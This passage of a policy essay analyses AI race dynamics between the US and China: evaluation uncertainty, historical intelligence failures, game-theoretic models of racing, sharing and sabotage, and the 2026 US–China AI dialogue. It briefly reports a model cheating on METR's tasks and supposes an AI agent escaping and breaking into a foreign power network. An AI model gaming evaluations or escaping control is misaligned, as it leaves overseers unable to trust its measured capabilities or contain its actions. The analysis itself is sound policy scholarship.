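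In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and when it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

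Which model is ahead depends on the scoring method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while a score of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, puts it far ahead of both. All three models are American, but if one had been Chinese, Washington and Beijing could have disagreed about who was leading and by how much.

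These errors are large compared with China's lag of six to eight months. If time horizons double every four months, the distance from 11.3 to 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress, and the interval from 5 to 40 hours equals 12. The combined scores from Epoch AI and CAISI should be steadier.

Even without cheating, these estimates are uncertain. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. On the same assumption about doubling, that range covers about nine months of progress. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information for the evaluation, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. A foreign government relying on such reports would see only what the developer had agreed to release.

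The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gave two scores for the model on the foundation's test of how well AI learns unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but a government worried about dangerous capability would want the higher one, because it better shows what the model can do when its developer wants it to succeed.

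Some of the strongest models are also unavailable to outside testers. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Anthropic's pause on general releases in November had a similar effect. If American companies held back their models for five months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a lag of seven months measured from public releases would really be 12. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public but makes it harder for a nervous rival to judge the leader's position.

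### The missile gap, 1957–61

American officials once believed in a decisive Soviet lead that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy hundreds of such missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the new reconnaissance satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

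The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, without good evidence of how many they had produced. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but was reluctant to reveal them. Estimates of AI could go wrong in similar ways if analysts inferred a rival's progress from its chips or took companies' claims to investors at face value.

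The United States responded to the supposed gap by building missiles rather than attacking. Correcting the mistake did not remove the temptation to strike. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen used the lower estimates to sketch a first strike that might destroy the small Soviet force if war came. Kennedy never ordered one. Better information had shown the Americans that they were ahead, and a leading state can also have reasons to attack.

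### Iraq, 2003

The American and British governments argued that Iraq should be invaded because it had dangerous weapons, although it was far weaker than either of them. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear evidence included Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which experts at the Department of Energy thought were probably meant for conventional rockets. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

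Western intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear effort before the 1991 Gulf War, and analysts' fear of doing so again encouraged this mistake. Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons from inspectors before, and he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. When inspectors found nothing, suspicious governments could conclude that he had hidden the weapons successfully. The later dispute over Iran was largely about which step towards a bomb should count, but in Iraq the governments were wrong about whether the weapons existed at all.

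Better intelligence probably would not have prevented the Iraq War, because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. But the case shows how hard it is for an accused state to prove that it lacks a capability. This would be even harder with AI, because a trained model can be copied onto a few storage drives.

### Attacking on suspicion

In Fearon's model, both states can see the coming shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014) drop this assumption in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from economic growth that would have happened anyway. If the rival can see the investment, it can deter it by threatening preventive war, and peace prevails. If the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to invest in secret and present the rival with a fait accompli. Knowing this,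 the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

A state's temptation to start a secret AI project depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose the project would bring a gain of 10 if it succeeded and a loss of 20 if a rival discovered and destroyed it. If the chance of discovery is q, the project is worthwhile when 10(1 − q) > 20q, that is, when q is below one in three. A threat of sabotage can therefore deter secret projects without perfect intelligence, but only if they are likely enough to be found.

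If its threats work, a government also has to be more sceptical of the alarms it still receives, because a smaller share of them will be real. In the earlier example, one case in ten involved a decisive lead and 37% of alarms were real. If deterrence reduced such cases to one in fifty, only about 10% of alarms would be real.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how suspicion builds up over time. One state must master two stages to build nuclear weapons. In each period, a second state either learns which stage the builder has reached or learns nothing. It tolerates the programme until success seems close, then attacks. Both the programme's progress and the second state's discovery of it depend on chance. The builder may succeed by surprise, a crisis may pass when good intelligence arrives, or the second state may fight a "mistaken" war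 against a programme that had hardly progressed.

A lack of news can be enough to cause an attack. Let ε be the builder's chance of completing stage one in each period, and λ its chance of completing stage two once it gets there. The builder can also complete both stages in one period, with probability ελ. Suppose ε is 30% and λ is 10%. After one period, there is a 70% chance that the builder is still in stage one, a 27% chance (30% × 90%) that it is in stage two, and a 3% chance that it has a bomb. The watcher would have seen a bomb, so if it has seen none and had no other news, its estimate of the chance that the builder is in stage two is 27/97, or 28%. Bas and Coe derive a general formula, which gives the figures below.

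| Periods without news | Suspicion if stage two is hard (λ = 10%) | Suspicion if stage two is easy (λ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 27% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 36% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

If stage two is hard, a watcher that attacks once it is two-thirds sure the builder has reached that stage will attack after four silent periods, with a 30% chance that the builder is still in stage one. If stage two is easy, the watcher's suspicion never rises above 43%, because a builder that had reached stage two would probably have finished already. But the watcher can't safely wait as long when stage two is easy, so it may attack at a lower level of suspicion.

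For AI, stage one might be the approach to fully automated research, and stage two the step from there to superintelligence. In the model, everyone notices when the builder succeeds, as with a nuclear test. A state that reached superintelligence might be able to hide it, at least briefly, in which case seeing no result would be much less reassuring than in the table.

There is some evidence for this pattern in nuclear history. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of the cases in which intelligence estimates put success less than four years away, and in 1.9% of the others. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. There can't have been many more than a dozen attacks, so the difference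 in attack rates could be partly due to chance. The finding fits a capability rule better than a lead rule, because the governments were following a programme's progress towards a known weapon.

Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. A watcher that expects good intelligence can wait for it before acting, and the builder may succeed in the meantime. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's result that perfectly visible investment can be deterred, but improving intelligence from poor to fairly good may only make the watcher more patient. Governments that agreed to partial inspections of AI projects could have the same problem if the inspections made them complacent about whatever the inspectors couldn't see.

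Uncertainty may also prevent some wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on commitment problems, drops the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power. Instead, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in standard models. A government unsure that its rival will become dominant has less reason to accept the certain losses of an attack. Estimates based on past progress could be badly wrong, though, if automated research suddenly accelerated AI development.

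### Whether faster progress would be safer

If uncertainty causes mistaken attacks, a longer period of uncertainty makes them more likely. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is this "pre-AGI zone", in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but can't judge each other's capabilities, intentions or thresholds. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. A faster move to AGI could therefore be safer if rivals could observe one another's progress.

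In the earlier example, a government that makes one estimate a year, with a 16% chance of a false alarm each time, has an 82% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years but only a 29% chance in two. If events move five times as fast and the government checks five times as often, the chance over two years rises to 82%. Faster progress also makes each missed advance more harmful, because there is less time to recover from it.

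Kreps thinks AGI itself could reduce misunderstandings by simulating crises and showing leaders how a rival might interpret their actions. She acknowledges that governments could rely too heavily on such forecasts and that the systems could repeat flawed assumptions. Two rivals might also get different forecasts from different systems, and each would probably trust its own.

Her argument depends on moderate transparency, with published evaluations, visible computing power and disclosures about models. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. These methods would reveal large training runs without requiring anyone to hand over a model, but they would reveal much less about a better algorithm. Published evaluations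 also became harder to interpret in 2026 as models improved, which weakens her argument.

Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed makes developers careless. He writes that external testing, which once could last months, now takes days or weeks, partly because of competition. He also expected AI to outperform people at almost every valuable task done on a computer by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is right about the timing, the period of uncertainty is already short, and racing would mainly reduce the time for safety testing.

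Debs and Monteiro's model also suggests that peace depends on being able to see a rival's investment, not on how quickly the rival completes it. Governments could try to monitor rivals better without speeding up their own AI development, but the inspections that would reassure a rival could also show it how to catch up.

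## How each threshold changes the incentives to race and to share

A leading state whose rival follows the lead rule might not mind if inspections help the rival catch up, because a smaller gap gives the rival less reason to attack. Under the capability rule, the same help could produce a second dangerous project. The two rules therefore give states different incentives to race and to share long before anyone reaches a threshold, even if nobody carries out a threat.

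Suppose the leader is at 70 on the illustrative scale and its rival is at 60. The gap is 10 and the leader is below 80, so neither rule triggers action. If the leader gains 10 points while the rival stands still, it reaches 80 with a gap of 20 and crosses both thresholds at once. Assume for now that each government expects the other to act on the rule and that both know the scores exactly.

### What the lead rule rewards

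The leader can stay at 74 until the rival advances past 60. It can go on to 80 and teach the rival enough to reach 66, which keeps the gap at 14. It can hide its progress, so that the rival sees 74 when the true level is 80. Or it can attempt a breakout, advancing quickly to a level where the rival can no longer interfere.

A leader that mainly wants better medicine and faster growth loses little by sharing, since it still gets to 80, but one that wants to be far ahead loses a great deal, because its lead can never pass 14 points. If the leader normally gains 10 points a year and the rival 5, the gap reaches 15 after one year. To stay just inside the limit from then on, the leader has to halve its pace or give the rival another 5 points a year, which is half of its own annual gain.

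The rival can hold the leader back by not improving its own systems. If the rival stays at 60, the leader must stop at 74, but if the rival reaches 70, the leader may go to 84. A government that feared the leader's systems might therefore prefer to stay slow, although it would have to do without better systems of its own. It could also pretend to be further behind than it is. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength during the missile gap, but under the lead rule the weaker side gains by looking weak, because a wide gap strengthens its claim to the leader's knowledge. The leader, by contrast, has reason to exaggerate its rival's ability.

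Theft has a similar effect to sharing. If the rival steals enough to climb from 60 to 68, the leader may advance to 82 without provoking an attack, so a leader that feared sabotage might guard its secrets less carefully. The rule doesn't limit how far the two can climb, so scores of 100 and 90 are as acceptable as 70 and 60.

### What the capability rule rewards

Under the capability rule, both states may race to 79. At the same rates as before, the leader gets there in about eleven months and the rival in nearly four years. The leader then has to wait almost three years while its lead shrinks from 14.5 points to nothing.

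A government that cared only about its relative position would prefer the lead rule when it was ahead and the capability rule when it was behind. The lead rule lets the leader stay up to 14 points ahead forever, while the capability rule lets the weaker state catch up completely if the leader obeys it. This may be surprising, because the lead rule seems to favor the weaker state and the capability rule seems neutral.

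With an absolute threshold of 80, sharing is harmless while both sides are well below it. The leader could raise the rival from 60 to 75 without breaking the rule, though this would leave the rival closer to the threshold. Helping the rival past 80 would create a new dangerous project, so the rule forbids it. Sharing research on controlling AI is harder to judge, because methods that make a model more obedient often make it more useful too.

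Theft matters most when the victim is near or above the capability threshold of 80. A thief who took a model at 85 would have a dangerous system, so every other state has an interest in the security of the most advanced laboratory, whichever country it is in. A state that intends to stay below 80 gains by letting others check its capability, while one that intends to cross gains by hiding it. Two states are most vulnerable to a breakout when they are equal and just below the threshold, at 79.

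The table assumes that other states believe the threat.

| | Lead rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | The rival gains freely until it is itself 15 points ahead. The leader can go only 14 points beyond the rival. | Both gain up to 79. Beyond that, only a state that expects to escape the response gains. |
| Sharing | The rival gains knowledge, and the leader gains permission to advance. | Both can gain below 80. Past it, the giver helps to create a danger to itself. |
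| Theft | The rival gains, and the leader loses part of its lead but can advance further. | The thief gains below 80. Above it, the theft endangers everyone, including the thief. |
| Secrecy | The leader gains by hiding progress, and the rival by hiding strength. | Only a state that means to cross the line gains. |

### Precautions when a rival is close

The example so far leaves out how careful each state is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing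 a disaster.

Each team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the next team by Δ and takes precautions s. The follower can win only if it takes fewer precautions than the leader by more than Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays out of the contest as long as

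s ≤ Δ/e,

and the leader, who wants to be as safe as possible without losing, chooses exactly Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. A narrow gap or a bitter rivalry makes the leader less careful.

Suppose a state could gain 20 points on the illustrative scale by abandoning every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster for three gaps that the lead rule allows.

| Gap | Chance of disaster at full enmity (e = 1) | At half enmity (e = 0.5) |
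|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 85% | 70% |
| 10 points | 50% | 0% |
| 14 points | 30% | 0% |

At full enmity, the leader needs a 20-point gap to take every precaution, but under the lead rule a 15-point gap invites sabotage. The leader therefore can't take every precaution without inviting sabotage unless enmity falls to about 0.7, at which point a 14-point gap is enough. These numbers depend on the assumed 20 points, but the conflict exists whenever the gap that invites sabotage is smaller than the gap a hostile leader needs to be careful.

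Sharing narrows the gap, which makes the leader less careful, but it may also reduce enmity, which makes the leader more careful. If the leader's help cuts the gap from 10 points to 5, enmity has to fall by half to keep the risk the same. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects because they expect these steps to reduce enmity. A leader that shared only because it feared sabotage might narrow the gap without reducing enmity.

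The capability rule stops the race while both sides obey it, and resembles the agreements that Armstrong and colleagues suggest for especially dangerous races. But if it broke down when both states were at 79, they would resume the race with no gap between them, and in the model neither would then take any precautions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the chances of disaster below for a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

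| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak may gamble because it is unlikely to win otherwise, and a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions. Still, when enmity is low and capability matters little to who wins, making every team's position public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

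This is a problem for both rules because both need information, but the lead rule needs more. It requires each state to know the size of the gap, and in the model that knowledge makes the leader cut corners. Under the capability rule, inspectors could certify that each project is below 80 without saying how far below. This would reveal less about who is ahead, at least until both states were close to the line.

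The model is very simple. Teams in it cannot sabotage each other or choose how much to invest, a team that finishes second gets no use from its AI, and the winner's AI is assumed to transform the world. If a runner-up could build an almost equally good system a few months later, it would have less reason to take risks to finish first.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the decision to race. Two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them will develop AGI first and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which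 stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

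Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 10. The advantage from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than c, so both race. If the winner could promise to share enough of the benefits to raise B, the loser's payoff, to 70, the advantage would fall to 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is less than c, and restraint could hold. Sharing the benefits therefore makes racing less attractive even if nobody shares the technology, as long as the loser believes that the winner will keep its promise when it no longer has to.

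Adding sabotage, which Abraham and her co-authors don't include, reveals a difference between the two rules. Suppose a sabotaged country loses 30, and accelerating takes a project past the dangerous level. Under the lead rule, a country loses the 30 only if it accelerates alone, since two countries that accelerate together stay level. Under the capability rule, every country that accelerates loses it. The table shows what a country gains or loses by accelerating instead of staying careful.

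| Threat | If the rival is careful | If the rival is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| None | +14 | +24 |
| Lead rule | −16 | +24 |
| Capability rule | −16 | −6 |

Either threat can keep two careful countries careful. But once both are racing, the lead rule gives neither a reason to stop, however severe the penalty. The capability rule gives both a reason to stop if the penalty is more than 24 and each believes the other will enforce the rule even while breaking it itself. A penalty of 20 would be too small.

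The lead rule does better if sabotage also slows the country that accelerates. A careful country could then keep its chances even by relying on sabotage instead of racing. The rival at 60 that holds the leader to 74 by standing still is in the same position. This approach requires sabotage that works and a government willing to stay behind and trust it.

Abraham and her co-authors then extend the game to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and until then each country earns smaller returns from ordinary AI. Suppose these returns are 3 a round if both are careful, 1 if both accelerate, and 5 for a country that accelerates alone. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other accelerates, restraint is the better choice for each as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a round is below about 43%. As with a pledge not to attack, restraint is easier to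 sustain while AGI still seems distant, so a threshold has a better chance if states agree on it early.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies*, by Philip Root, is more pessimistic about whether repeated play encourages cooperation. In Root's basic game, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome and neither country waits for a threshold. A state that holds back until a gap reaches 15 or a project reaches 80 is already showing restraint, and it needs a reason to. Root adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, then repeated play, then preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition more intense. He finds that only cumulative shared risks, such as misuse, proliferation and misaligned AI, could create the conditions for cooperation. The two RAND studies disagree about whether repetition helps, but both find that states are more likely to cooperate when they fear a shared danger.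 That favours the capability rule, which is based on such a danger.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that the reasons people give for racing already justify the fear. They start from two assumptions made by those who want the United States to build superintelligence first: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. If so, they argue, a race could lead to war with a frightened rival. It could also lead to a loss of control, because a decisive advantage would probably require an extremely fast jump in capability, leaving little time to develop safeguards. Even a successful American project would give the few people who controlled it enough power to threaten democracy at home.

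Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game. Each state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only if it expects the other to. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two figures, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

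The result is sensitive to how bad it is to be left behind. Being at an adversary's mercy is meant to be the worst case, but its payoff of 0 is only slightly worse than the 1 that each state gets from racing. If the payoff were −50, a state would need to be 86% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. In the paper's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. To change its mind, verification would have to make it more than 90% sure that China was not building superintelligence, which is a demanding standard for inspectors who might have to find a secret project.

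Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, agree with Katzke and Futerman that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Lowy Institute commentary on the AGI race describes the opposite outcome, a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear each other more. The two sides disagree about how large the harm from racing is and how large the harm from losing is.

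*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a problem for the leader whether or not its research stays secret. If a rival can steal the research, it keeps pace and the leader gains little from racing. If the rival can't steal it, it may attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but data centres on that scale are hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. The lead rule encourages this kind of close race, in which the leader in Armstrong's model takes the fewest precautions.

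They want an agreement not to build superintelligence, which is a capability rule for both sides, and they think fear of war might be enough to enforce it. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell from ordinary AI work because it would need the largest data centres, but they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

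### A shared programme

The fullest form of sharing would be a single programme. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short essay, argues for centralised AI development under multilateral oversight that every member could verify. Its main premise is that the world will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive. States would then have a reason to strike early, because none could be sure how much time was left, and any front-runner would look like a threat to countries without firm assurances. Countries would work towards the shared programme through increasingly ambitious milestones, with a way to slow or pause development during disputes.

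Two states in one programme have no gap between them, so the lead rule would never apply. Armstrong's model also favours merging teams, since a merged team has no rival to beat by cutting corners. The capability rule would still apply when the joint programme reached 80, but there would be only one dangerous project to watch and no competitor to hurry it. This is a clear advantage over two national projects that swap results.

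Governments that lead would object first, because they would be giving up an advantage for an assurance. The essay asserts that the economic gains would be similar whether countries worked together or alone, but it gives no figures, and a government that already expected to win would doubt it. Companies would object to losing control of their most valuable products. The strongest objection is that a partner could leave. If the joint programme had reached 85, a government that left with its knowledge could soon have its own project at 85, and the other partner would face a nearly equal rival that it had helped to create.

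Countries outside the programme would also have grounds to object. According to the essay, a decisive AI would threaten everyone else whether a state or a coalition built it. A joint American and Chinese programme would leave Russia or India facing a wider gap than before, and under the lead rule either might see a reason to sabotage it. Opening membership to all would remove that reason but make secrets harder to keep. Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power would also remain, since nobody outside a single programme with no competitor would be strong enough to check it. Anyone who thinks nobody can yet build superintelligence safely would object to the programme's aim, however many governments supervised it.

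### Export controls and the American lead

American policy has mostly done the opposite. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in 2023 it moved to limit some American investment in Chinese technology. Abraham and colleagues note that successive administrations have used such measures to promote innovation at home and to keep critical technology from competitors. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 stressed American leadership, and President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

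If China followed the lead rule, export controls would partly defeat their own purpose. Suppose they cut the rival's progress from 5 points a year to 3. The gap would then reach 15 in less than nine months instead of a year, and from then on the leader could advance by only 3 points a year without inviting sabotage. The leader would have to go even more slowly if the controls worked better. Export controls would have a clearer benefit under the capability rule. The rival would need more than six years to reach 79 instead of nearly four, which would give the world more time before a second project neared the threshold. The leader would still have to stop at 79.

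A government might reasonably ignore the first calculation if it doubted that China would ever act on the lead rule. Supporters of controls can also defend them without aiming at a decisive lead, by arguing that they keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons or allow more time for safety work. Armstrong's model gives some support to the second argument, because a leader with a larger gap has more room to be careful. But the leader could use the extra time to go faster instead.

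### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. In its document, the White House didn't specify which agencies would run the channel, how it would work or which kinds of incident would require its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

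Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A state that is behind in AI has good reason to want common rules and wide access, while a state that is ahead has reason to prefer bilateral talks. Neither government's position shows what it would accept in a binding agreement.

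Experts VOA interviewed expected neither technological cooperation nor a comprehensive agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. The two governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

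The follow-up came in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue with China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology.

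These measures could make either rule less dangerous, though they limit neither the gap nor the level of capability. If an American agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for the start of a sabotage campaign. A quick, honest warning through an incident channel could prevent that, but a government that wanted to hide how capable its systems had become would be reluctant to report incidents. Shared testing methods could reduce disagreements over who is ahead and by how much, and they would reveal less than sharing models would.

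### Whether a wider lead invites sabotage

The lead rule predicts that a state will eventually respond to a growing American lead with sabotage. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies during an AI race. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The companies usually raced, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally.

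Games of this kind show that informed people find such an attack plausible, but no one dies if the players misjudge the response. Players also arrive expecting AI to matter enormously, and real leaders may not. RAND's Breakwater game is still at too early a stage to help.

There is no publicly known Chinese sabotage of an American AI project, although the American chip controls are now four years old. China has responded by spending heavily on its own chip industry. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened the controls, China also banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Chinese companies have also learned from American models. China probably has some means of sabotage, since American agencies said in February 2024 that hackers working for the Chinese state had positioned themselves inside American energy,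 water and transport networks so they could disrupt them in a crisis.

The lead rule's supporters can explain this record easily. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States had an advantage but that China remained close enough to believe it could catch up. That is the third of Katzke and Futerman's conditions for a race without war. On their account, Beijing holds back because it still hopes to win, and controls that ended this hope would increase the danger of war. On Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, China instead holds back because no lead would threaten its survival. The two explanations predict the same behaviour while the gap is six to eight months but different behaviour if it grows to several years, so the years since 2022 can't show which is right.

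A wider lead could also raise the risk of war even if no one attacks a laboratory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI could lead to conflict between the two countries and undo progress towards a global framework for AI safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a Chinese government that feared falling behind permanently might see the island's factories as part of the cause.

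According to a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, the game's developers thought that a state behind in the race would probably feel justified in attacking if no existing treaty would protect its autonomy after the leader deployed its AI. This suggests that the lead alone did not make an attack seem reasonable, and that a guarantee of autonomy might allow a larger gap without provoking an attack. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods do not provide that guarantee.
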